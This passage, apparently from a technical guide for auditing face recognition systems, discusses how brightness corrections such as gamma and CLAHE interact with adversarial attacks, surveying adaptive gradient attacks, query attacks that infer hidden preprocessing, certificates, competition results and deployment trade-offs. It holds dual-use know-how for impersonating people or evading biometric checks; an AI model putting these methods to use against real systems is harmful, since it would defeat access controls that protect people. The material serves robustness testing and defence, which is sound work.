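Each BPDA step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, until the results stopped improving.

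If attackers know the type of correction but not its settings, they can average the attack over plausible settings, and may lose little effectiveness by doing so. When Croft and colleagues included several preprocessing variants in their attacks on faces, the attacks became slightly weaker against the system they originally targeted, but not enough to affect the success rate.

### Checking that the aware attack works

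A low success rate can mean either a secure system or a broken attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a broken one:

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- Attacks without access to the network succeed more often than attacks with full access.
- Success stays below 100% even with an unlimited budget.
- Random changes within the budget succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

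Testing with an unlimited perturbation budget is a particularly easy check for impersonation attacks. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can submit a photograph of the target, so the attack's success rate should reach about the rate at which the system accepts genuine pairs.

If a correction has a usable gradient, the tester can compare an attack that uses that gradient with one that uses BPDA's substitute. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) made this comparison on two pictures, and the true gradient always did better. If the substitute had done better, the true gradient would have been unreliable.

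Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the attack is as strong as it could be. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls its own longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried aware attacks. The team found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen, and concluded that nobody can automate this part of a test. An audit therefore needs time for a person to study the correction and adapt the attack to it.

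### A claim that depends on a hidden correction

*Blind Pre-Processing* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes a defence that includes a non-linear brightness curve. The defence applies tanh to each pixel, with a gain of 1 at black (0) and 0.42 at white (1). It then smooths the picture, normalizes it, rounds it to 15 levels and writes each level as a thermometer code, a row of ones followed by zeros. For example, with ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros.

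The paper reports that accuracy under attack on handwritten digits rose from 0% to 98.29% without adversarial training. It reports 86.66% on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training.

These figures are for an attacker who knows the network's structure, weights and training data but not the preprocessing. The design hides the preprocessing in hardware that needs a secret key, and the attacker can't send test pictures through it. Rakin and colleagues also ask that future attacks succeed without approximating the hidden layer's gradient, which rules out BPDA. The procedure above calls for an aware attack and a query attack, and the claim has been tested with neither.

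The attack they did use is a version of PGD for thermometer codes, with seven steps in the test on digits. Athalye and colleagues had found this attack weak. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, it left a network with ordinary thermometer encoding at 50% accuracy, while BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. When the network was also adversarially trained, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. Those experiments did not include the tanh curve or the hidden hardware, so they cast doubt on the claim without disproving it.

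The secrecy may also be hard to maintain. Rakin and colleagues assume the attacker can see the training data before and after preprocessing, and a network could learn to imitate the hidden step from those pairs. They argue that the key makes this practically impossible. But a face recognition system has to process the face of anyone who stands in front of it, so an attacker can send pictures through the hidden step and get a decision for each one.

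### Attacks that only query the system

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that needs only the system's final answer. It starts with a heavily changed picture that the system already gets wrong, then reduces the change step by step while checking that the answer stays wrong. For impersonation, the attacker could start with a photograph of the target and gradually change it towards a picture of their own face.

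Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied how preprocessing affects such attacks. Many preprocessing steps turn slightly different pictures into the same output, so an unaware attacker wastes queries on changes that never reach the network. The aware attacks avoid this in two ways:

- For cropping and resizing, the attack searches directly among pictures of the network's own input size. It then calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the one it found.
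- For rounding, compression and learned denoising, the attack favours changes that survive the preprocessing.

The experiments used an ImageNet classifier. The table shows the average size of the change that one attack, HopSkipJump, needed to cause any error. Size is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. A smaller number means a stronger attack.

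| Preprocessing | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 4-bit depth | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a learned denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

As in the invented audit, every preprocessing step looked protective when the attacker didn't know about it. But with JPEG compression or 4-bit depth, an attacker who knew about the step needed a smaller change to the image than with no preprocessing. However, 4-bit depth still gave some protection when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label.

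According to the paper's summary, aware attacks recover the strength they have against the classifier alone, but the denoiser is an exception because it still forced the attacker to make a change about three times as large. More queries did not help the unaware attacks catch up with the aware ones. In one comparison, the unaware attacks stopped improving after about 10,000 queries.

The attacker doesn't need to know the preprocessing in advance. In the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first finds two pictures that differ by one level in one pixel but get different answers, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change is likely to alter at least one of the answers. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and makes changes to both pictures that this step would erase. If the answers stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On models hosted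 by Hugging Face, this took about 50 queries for common resizing settings, 52 for cropping and 70 for JPEG compression. When the attacker had to consider every size from 200 to 800 pixels, it took 632 queries on average.

The same idea could reveal a brightness correction, although these experiments included neither faces nor such corrections. An attacker could test for global equalization by adding a few levels to every pixel, because equalization cancels that change unless some pixels reach white. If the software rounds to 8 bits, the attacker could also test for a particular γ by using levels that this γ merges. For example, levels 200 and 201 merge with γ = 0.5 but not with γ = 0.6.

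After identifying a gamma correction, the attacker can reverse it by submitting z^(1/γ), where z is the picture meant for the network.

A door system that locks users out after five failed attempts would stop most query attacks, while an online service might allow thousands of attempts. The tester should use the same limit as the real system and report it with the results.

### Several lighting levels

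The gain varies with brightness, so the same perturbation budget has a different effect in different light. An adaptive correction may also apply a different curve to each picture, so the tester should save the settings with each result.

Photographs taken in dim light make better test images than bright photographs darkened by software. Dividing the brightness of an 8-bit picture by four leaves only 64 levels and reduces the sensor noise along with the brightness of the face. A photograph taken in dim light has more noise relative to the face, which the correction will amplify. Side lighting needs its own test because the correction then applies a wide range of gains across a single face.

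The tester should photograph each person on several occasions at each lighting level, because scores in the sticker experiments described earlier varied more between sessions than between dark and bright light. The tester should use the same threshold at every lighting level unless the real system changes it.

### What a certificate for gamma changes covers

A certificate of robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a network's answer will stay the same under a stated range of changes to the picture. Muravev and Petiushko calculated such certificates for gamma correction. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of the picture, applies a random γ to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer.

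If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, it stays the same for every γ between

γ₁ = √(ln p / ln ½) and γ₂ = √(ln(1 − p) / ln ½)

With p = 0.9, the guarantee covers exponents from 0.39 to 1.82. With p = 0.6, it covers only 0.86 to 1.15. The software estimates p from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in most of the experiments).

Muravev and Petiushko tested object classifiers, but their method could also be applied to a face system, with "accept" and "reject" as the two possible answers. The certificate would show that a moderate change in brightness can't reverse the decision. Each decision would take many network runs, and the method may not make the system more robust in practice. On CIFAR-10, training on pictures with altered gamma gave nearly the same measured robustness without smoothing.

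The certificate doesn't cover adversarial perturbations, because gamma correction gives equally bright pixels the same new brightness. If two neighbouring pixels both have a brightness of 0.25, PGD can raise one and lower the other, which no value of γ can do. The images that gamma correction can produce from one original all lie along a single curve, while an attacker can change each of the 37,632 colour values in a 112 × 112 pixel crop separately.

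A second version of the method does tolerate small pixel changes, because it has to allow for 8-bit rounding. It adds random noise to the copies and covers a total change of about 0.2, measured as in the query experiments. An attack that changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels makes a total change of about 1.7. An auditor who sees "certified robust" in a specification should therefore ask which changes the certificate covers.

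### Dodging, impersonation and uncertainty

A success rate from a limited number of pairs is only an estimate. For a rate p measured on n independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the invented audit, the 72% has an interval of about 68% to 76%. To compare two versions on the same pairs, the tester should count the pairs on which they differ. If b pairs fall only with the correction and c only without it, the difference and its interval are

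(b − c)/n ± (1.96/n) · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

If an attack succeeds on 88 of the auditor's 400 pairs only with CLAHE and on 40 only without it, its success rate is 12 points higher with CLAHE, with a confidence interval of about 7 to 17 points. With the same proportions in a test of 50 pairs, the interval would run from −3 to 27, and the auditor couldn't tell whether CLAHE helped or hurt robustness.

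These formulas give intervals that are too narrow if the same people appear in many pairs. In that case, the tester can repeatedly draw a random sample of people, recalculate the rate and see how much it varies. Even a measured rate of zero is uncertain, since no successes in 200 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

### The IJCB 2025 challenge

A public competition shows why evaluators need to report attack success alongside clean errors, with separate figures for dodging and impersonation. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held with the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). It had one track for detecting attacked pictures and another for building recognition systems to withstand attacks.

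Teams trained their entries on public face pictures and examples of ten attacks. The hidden test contained 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 impostor pairs of good-quality pictures similar to visa photographs. The organizers calculated the gradient attacks on an ArcFace network that was not among the entries. They also used two simpler dodging attacks, one that drew a grid of black lines over the face and one that altered the most significant bits of the pixel values.

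The table shows attack success rates for three of the four entries in the second track. The fourth was nearly identical to the entry in the middle column.

| Test | FaceNet with Gaussian blur | Learned restoration before recognition | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, equal error rate | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, altered bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
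| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

The entry with Gaussian blur won, and Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur with much of its success. The results can't confirm this, because the organizers did not test the same network without the blur, and the winning entry also had by far the lowest error on clean images. None of the attacks accounted for an entry's preprocessing, so the results apply only to attackers unaware of it. Learned restoration did better than blurring against PI-FGSM, which concentrates its changes in small patches.

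The adversarially trained network shows how errors on unattacked images can inflate an attack's measured success rate. The paper doesn't state which threshold defines a successful attack. If the threshold was near the equal error rate point, this network would have accepted about 39% of impostor pairs without any attack, and the attacks would have added only about 8 percentage points.

A tester can't infer how often dodging succeeds from how often impersonation does, or the reverse, because which is easier varies between systems. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging was easier for every team. Their figures support this for the blur and restoration entries under the two attacks used for both goals, but the adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to impersonation, as was the system in Mahmoudifar's thesis.

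The detection track produced a network that missed only 0.19% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. A brightness correction placed before such a detector would change the traces it detects, so a tester should run the two in the same order as the real system.

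## Whether to use a correction, and how to set it

A correction is worth adding only if it reduces errors on badly lit faces enough to justify the extra testing and any extra risk from attacks. The direct evidence from face networks is old. It shows a large benefit under severe lighting but doesn't cover mild lighting.

### What corrections gain on clean pictures

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel, 2016) tested two early face networks on Extended Yale B. The gallery pictures of its 38 people had nearly frontal light, and the probes had light from increasingly steep angles. For the two steepest ranges, the paper also tested Tan and Triggs's illumination correction. The table shows the share of probes that the software matched to the right person.

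| Angle between light and camera | VGG-Face | VGG-Face, corrected | Lightened CNN | Lightened CNN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25° | 100% | – | 82.4% | – |
| 35–50° | 88.4% | – | 18.4% | – |
| 60–77° | 46.6% | 71.8% | 8.5% | 26.3% |
| More than 77° | 13.9% | 73.8% | 4.3% | 24.9% |

Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel suggest that the networks failed when light came from steep angles because they had learned mainly from well-lit celebrity photographs. They did not try the correction at the milder angles. At 20–25°, VGG-Face was already right every time, so a correction could only have lowered its accuracy or left it unchanged.

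Including the whole head in the crop recovered part of the lost accuracy without changing brightness. VGG-Face's accuracy without correction rose from 46.6% to 56.6% at 60–77°, and from 13.9% to 27.6% at the steepest angles. An operator can try a wider crop before adding a correction if the network's training pictures also showed the whole head.

*Understanding Unconventional Preprocessors in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Identification* (Olisah and Smith, 2019) compared several kinds of preprocessing on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Histogram equalization was the best of the illumination corrections, followed by local contrast normalization. But the test covered only ten people, and the network was trained on ImageNet's general photographs, with only its last layer retrained on faces. The highest accuracy, 72.7%, came from reducing each colour channel to 7 levels, compared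 with 70.7% for the best result on ordinary pictures. The percentages are consistent with a test of 352 pictures, in which case the difference would be seven pictures.

In a newer comparison, Huang and Huang tested their learned tone curve, GC-ART, against classical corrections on CIFAR-10, which is not a face dataset. They trained a new classifier for each correction, then measured its accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with artificially altered brightness or contrast.

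| Correction | Clean | Brightened | Reduced contrast | Darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 85.8% | 46.3% | 85.9% |
| Gamma, γ = 2.2 | 92.2% | 85.8% | 47.7% | 88.7% |
| Global equalization | 89.8% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| CLAHE | 90.0% | 75.1% | 58.7% | 82.9% |
| GC-ART | 92.1% | 85.4% | 48.5% | 87.2% |

Equalization did so well on pictures with reduced contrast or brightness because both changes preserve the order of the pixels from darkest to brightest, which lets equalization largely undo them. Huang and Huang warn that the advantage may not hold for real night-time pictures, which have cast shadows and sensor noise.

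Gamma correction improved accuracy on darkened images without lowering it on clean ones. The paper doesn't state its gamma formula, but the improvement is more consistent with x^(1/γ), which brightens images, than with x^γ.

CLAHE performed about as well as global equalization on clean pictures and worse on all three kinds of altered picture. It may do better on faces. With OpenCV's default grid, each tile of a 32 × 32 pixel picture would hold only 16 pixels, too few for a useful histogram. None of the alterations was local, so the test also included no side lighting for CLAHE to correct.

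### Recent face networks

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of how brightness correction affects the accuracy of recent face recognition networks. Other preprocessing still affects their accuracy. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that ArcFace's accuracy on LFW was 81.7% with an existing set of embeddings and 98.8% with embeddings recalculated from aligned faces. That leaves only 1.2 points to gain, so ordinary LFW pictures can hardly show a benefit from brightness correction. A useful test needs pictures taken in the lighting in which the system will be used.

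More recent evidence concerns face detection, and most of it comes from DARK FACE, a set of night-time pictures of streets, parks and other public places. An and colleagues report that their low-light enhancer, fine-tuned together with the detector DSFD, improved detection by more than 13.2% over DSFD alone. In *TSCnet* (2025), the best combination of an enhancer with DSFD reached an average precision of 0.394, where 1 would mean finding every face with no false alarms. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) put fixed enhancers in front of a different detector, YOLOv5, trained from scratch, and found that the choice of enhancer affected the result.

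These experiments support brightening a picture to find the face in it, but they don't show that the brightened face is easier to recognize. A designer can give the detector a brightened copy, then use the detected position to cut the face from the original picture, so that the recognition network receives an uncorrected face. An attacker could still move the crop by misleading the detector, so a robustness test should include the brightened copy.

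### No correction, or one added to a trained network

Leaving out the correction is the right starting point, because it adds no code, no settings and nothing further to attack. It does lead to more false rejections in bad light, and how many depends on how often the light is bad.

The GC-ART figures illustrate the trade-off. Global equalization lost 2.4 percentage points on clean pictures and gained 3.9 on darkened ones. If a share p of all pictures is dark, equalization raises average accuracy only if

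3.9p > 2.4(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 38%. For pictures with reduced contrast, where equalization gained 42.9 points, p would only need to be above about 5%. Operators can make the same calculation with their own system's false rejection rates, measured separately in good and bad light. If the correction doesn't help on clean pictures, they don't need to run the attack tests.

Adding a correction to an already trained network takes little effort, and the Extended Yale B results show that it can help a great deal in severe lighting. However, the network was not trained on corrected faces, so its response to them is harder to predict. The operator also has to recalculate the gallery embeddings and set a new threshold.

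### Training with the correction

Training the network on corrected faces lets it adapt to them, but cannot restore information that the correction removes. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on equalized pictures still lost 2.4 points on clean ones. Training also costs far more than adding a correction, and many operators buy a network they can't retrain.

A developer who is able to retrain the model can include badly lit faces in the training pictures instead of using a correction. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel recommend either this or preprocessing. In the GC-ART experiment, the classifier without a correction was trained on pictures darkened by up to half and had 85.9% accuracy on test pictures with 10% to 80% of their original brightness.

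To choose between these options, a developer should compare four systems at the same false acceptance rate:

- the original network without a correction
- the original network with the correction
- a network retrained on varied lighting without the correction
- a network retrained on the same pictures with the correction

Without the third system, the developer could mistake a benefit of the new training pictures for a benefit of the correction. Each system also needs to be tested with its own aware attack, because retraining can change robustness as well as accuracy. If the correction is a learned enhancer, joint adversarial training can limit the damage the enhancer does under attack.

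### A tone curve or a local correction

A fixed tone curve suits faces that are evenly dim, but it does little to correct side lighting. Its gain follows from a formula, an attack that accounts for the curve is easy to calculate, and its output at each pixel doesn't depend on other pixels.

Local corrections address side lighting directly. The Tan and Triggs chain produced its largest gain on Extended Yale B where the light came most steeply from the side. But local corrections also give an attacker more ways to influence each pixel, and a tester needs a more elaborate attack to find them.

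To choose between a local correction and a tone curve, the operator can test both on two sets of photographs of the same people, one taken in dim, even light and the other with a lamp to the side. If the local correction lowers the false rejection rate only in the side-lit set, its value depends on how often side lighting occurs at the site, and moving a lamp may be a cheaper solution. If the tone curve does about as well in both sets, it is the better choice because its behaviour under attack is easier to check.

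Global equalization can't remove side lighting, and an attacker can change its curve, so its strong CIFAR-10 results are not enough to prefer it to a fixed gamma curve for faces.

### Choosing a clip limit

A clip limit that gives the best accuracy can amplify perturbations much more than necessary. In *The effect of image enhancement algorithms on convolutional neural networks*, Rodríguez-Rodríguez, Molina-Cabello and colleagues tried CLAHE limits of 5, 10, 30 and 50 on darkened ImageNet pictures, with a grid of 5 × 5 tiles. They chose 10 because it gave the best accuracy on the darkest pictures. They did not test limits below 5 or any attacks.

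In the earlier example of a smooth cheek, a limit of 10 gives a gain of about 10.6 for a change to one pixel, compared with 2.9 for a limit of 2. For faces, a tester could start at 2 and raise the limit in steps, measuring the false rejection rate in bad light and the success rate of an aware attack at each step. The sensible setting is the lowest limit beyond which recognition barely improves.

The tester should keep the picture size and number of tiles fixed during this comparison. On small crops, rounding can make several limits have the same effect, so the tester should also check that each new limit changes the output.

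### Fixed or random settings

A system could choose γ or the clip limit at random for each picture, so that an attacker can't know the exact correction in advance. Moderate randomness in γ changes the gain only slightly, as the table shows for a skin pixel with a brightness of 0.16.

| γ | Brightness after correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.25 |

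The recognition network has to handle corrected brightness that varies by about 37 levels, while the attacker's perturbation stays almost the same size. The network's response can still vary with the brightness, but an attacker can compensate for this by averaging over several values of γ.

Random settings also give an attacker a reason to try again. Suppose an attack works with 20% of the possible settings, and the system chooses a new one for each attempt. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is

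1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Genuine users face the same uncertainty, because a photograph can pass with one setting and fail with another. The operator may then loosen the threshold to avoid complaints, which makes it easier for impostors to pass.

To decide whether randomizing the correction's settings helps, a tester should attack both the fixed and random versions with full knowledge of their settings, average the attack over the random choices, and allow as many attempts as the real system does. Fixed settings are easier to reproduce and audit, so they are preferable unless the random version does clearly better in this test.

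### Correcting only badly lit pictures

Some corrections help dark pictures and harm bright ones, which is a reason to apply them only to dark pictures. Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues divided the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by factors of 1 to 10 and used them to test networks that had not been trained on corrected pictures. A logarithmic curve raised AlexNet's accuracy by around 40 percentage points at a factor of 10, but lowered accuracy at factors of about 1 to 3. Gamma correction with γ = 0.5 helped dark pictures less, but it also did less harm to bright ones.

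Switching a correction on or off at a fixed brightness threshold creates a weakness. Suppose the software applies γ = 0.5 whenever the average brightness of the face is below level 60. In an evenly lit face at level 59, the correction brightens the skin to about level 123. If an attacker raises every pixel by 2 levels, the face crosses the threshold and the software leaves it uncorrected at level 61, so a 2-level change in the input changes the output by about 62 levels.

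The software could avoid this jump by raising γ steadily from 0.5 to 1 as the average brightness rises from level 40 to level 80. Brightening an evenly lit face from level 60 to 68 would still darken the output, because the correction weakens faster than the input brightens, but only by about 3 levels. A wider transition would reduce this effect.

Average brightness also depends on skin tone, so the rule may apply the correction to images of darker-skinned people even in good light. For a fixed camera, a separate light sensor is a better basis for the decision, and a perturbation in the image can't change the sensor's reading.

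The tester should attack pictures on both sides of the transition and allow each attacked picture to end up on either side. Reporting how often the software corrects pictures of people with different skin tones in the same light would show whether the rule responds to lighting rather than to skin tone.

### Settings chosen by ethnicity

*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* uses higher CLAHE and gamma settings for African subjects than for Central Asian and East Asian subjects because, according to the paper, darker skin reflects 30% to 50% less light under standard illumination. The settings come from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Fairness-Aware Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Local Binary Patterns* (Ndibwile, Landon and Tuyisenge, 2025).

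The 2026 paper doesn't give its gamma formula. The stated aim of making up for low reflectance suggests x^(1/γ), but doesn't confirm it. At a brightness of 0.16, the two possible formulas give these gains:

| Formula | African subjects, γ = 1.3 | Other subjects, γ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| x^γ, which darkens | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| x^(1/γ), which brightens | 1.17 | 1.04 |

CLAHE adds a further difference because its clip limit is 2.5 for African subjects and 2.0 for the others. In the smooth cheek tile, these limits give gains of about 3.4 and 2.9. If the pixel reaches the gamma step at a brightness of 0.16 in both cases, the combined gain for African subjects is about 32% higher than for the others with the brightening formula and about 9% lower with the darkening one.

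The settings could make one group easier to attack than another, but this is an inference from these gains. The study did not test adversarial perturbations, and the corrections amplify facial detail along with any perturbation. The study also concerns the detection of printed photographs and replayed videos, so it provides little evidence about how the settings would affect recognition.

The study doesn't show how much the settings improve fairness either. With one network, DeiT-S, the average error rates for African and East Asian subjects differed by only 0.13 percentage points, but the study didn't test shared settings for comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about whether DeiT-S used the group settings. The methods section says that every model received them, while the discussion says that DeiT-S achieved the small gap without such preprocessing, partly because of its design.

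A real system would also have to decide which group a person belongs to. In the experiment, this came from the dataset's folder names, but a camera at a door has no such labels. A wrong guess would apply the wrong gain, and an attacker might be able to influence the guess.

Better exposure or a single correction based on measured light would avoid this problem. To compare such a system with one that uses different settings for each group, a tester should report each group's error rate on clean images and the success rate of attacks that take the correction into account. Results should be separated by group because the overall average could improve while one group becomes easier to impersonate.

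### Using equalization to expose perturbations

The amplification that makes a correction risky for recognition can help a separate detector find attacked pictures. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features*, built such a detector in three steps:

1. Equalize the histogram within a small window that slides across the picture, which strengthens fine irregularities.
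2. Apply a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps fine detail.
3. Give the result to a neural network trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones.

The detector is based on the idea that natural texture follows the objects in a picture, while a perturbation looks locally disordered. Adding local equalization improved detection by about 4%. The complete detector recognized 97.7% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and more than 99% in some ImageNet tests, but none of the experiments used faces.

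Detection was much less reliable when the attack or the target network changed. A detector trained on PGD attacks against one ImageNet network, VGG19, was 99.5% accurate on attacks of the same kind. Its accuracy was only 50.4%, about chance if half the pictures were clean, on attacks made with an iterative version of FGSM against another network, ResNet152. Yin and colleagues suggest that the smaller perturbations in those attacks explain the drop.

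The experiments did not test an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. A face system would need that test, and an attack would count as successful only if the system accepts the wrong person and the detector does not flag the attack.

Because the equalized copy goes only to the detector, recognition accuracy on accepted pictures doesn't change, but the detector can raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 3% of clean pictures at a door with 1,000 genuine entries a day, about 30 people a day will need another check. A detector is worth considering where someone can deal with those alarms, but it is a poor substitute for a correction where the problem is dim light.

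### Perturbation inactivation

Another alternative is a filter designed to weaken attacks. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, start from the observation that changes in some directions affect a face network much less than others. In one small test with ArcFace, noise in one region of the face shifted the similarity score far less than equally strong noise in the other two. Their method rebuilds each face from patterns that should keep the person's features but exclude most of the perturbation:

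1. Principal component analysis of clean faces produces 2,500 basic patterns.
2. A neural network gives each pattern a probability of being useful for the picture in question.
3. The software selects patterns at random according to these probabilities.
4. It rebuilds the face, in grey, from the selected patterns alone and passes it to the recognition network.

The neural network learns from faces with random noise, not from attacked ones. The table shows ArcFace's equal error rate on LFW, where lower is better. DeepFool is an attack that searches for the nearest point where the decision changes.

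| Attack | No defence | Defence, unaware attack | Defence, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| FGSM | 42.0% | 6.2% | 14.5% |
| DeepFool | 89.5% | 7.9% | 34.7% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 29.8% | 63.3% |

The defence helped against every attack, but the system was still unusable under an aware PGD attack, where its equal error rate of 63.3% was worse than guessing. The overall size of the perturbations was 4% of the picture's, or roughly 5 levels per pixel for a picture of medium brightness.

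The defence worked better against a forehead sticker designed to make 1,000 people match one target. Without the defence, the sticker succeeded on 74.4% of them. With it, the sticker succeeded on 2.4% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 7.2% when the attacker did. The random choice of patterns may make an attack that accounts for the defence harder to calculate, so a tester should average the attack over many choices before relying on these figures.

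The filter makes the clean error rate more than four times as high, although the rate starts very low. On MegaFace, a larger test, the clean equal error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.8%. A site worried about printed stickers has a reason to try the filter despite the added errors, but a site that only wants to recognize people in the dark doesn't. If the system also uses a brightness correction, the developer should train the filter on corrected faces, because patterns learned from ordinary pictures may fit corrected ones badly.

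### Effects on deepfake detection

Some systems also check whether a face is a deepfake, an image or video that a neural network has generated or altered. Saeed, Haq and Malik (2025), in *Realism to Deception*, found that enhancing the face can interfere with this check. They applied six enhancement methods to fake faces from three public datasets and tested six detectors on the results. Three methods were ordinary smoothing filters, one smoothed the skin selectively, one restored the face with a neural network called GFPGAN, and one combined selective smoothing with GFPGAN.

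The detectors classified 36% to 53% of the fakes as real after mild Gaussian smoothing, and 71% to 87% after selective smoothing followed by GFPGAN. The paper doesn't report this rate for unenhanced fakes, so these figures don't show how much each method raised it. But the difference between the methods suggests that stronger restoration hides more of the traces the detectors rely on.

Training on enhanced fakes helped mainly against the enhancement used in training. The table shows the chance that one detector, Xception, ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face. Guessing would score 50%.

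| Xception's training | Test: edge-preserving smoothing | Test: selective smoothing | Test: selective smoothing and GFPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9% | 38.4% | 21.3% |
| Edge-preserving smoothing | 89.7% | 45.2% | 24.4% |
| Selective smoothing | 69.3% | 91.9% | 23.4% |
| Selective smoothing and GFPGAN | 68.2% | 71.4% | 90.3% |

None of the six methods Saeed and colleagues tested was a brightness or contrast correction, so their study does not show how gamma correction or CLAHE affects deepfake detection. The methods they tested are closest to a learned low-light enhancer that smooths noise or rebuilds facial detail. The simplest precaution is to run the deepfake detector on the picture as it arrives and apply the correction only to the copy used for recognition. If the camera has already enhanced the picture, the detector should be trained on pictures from that camera.
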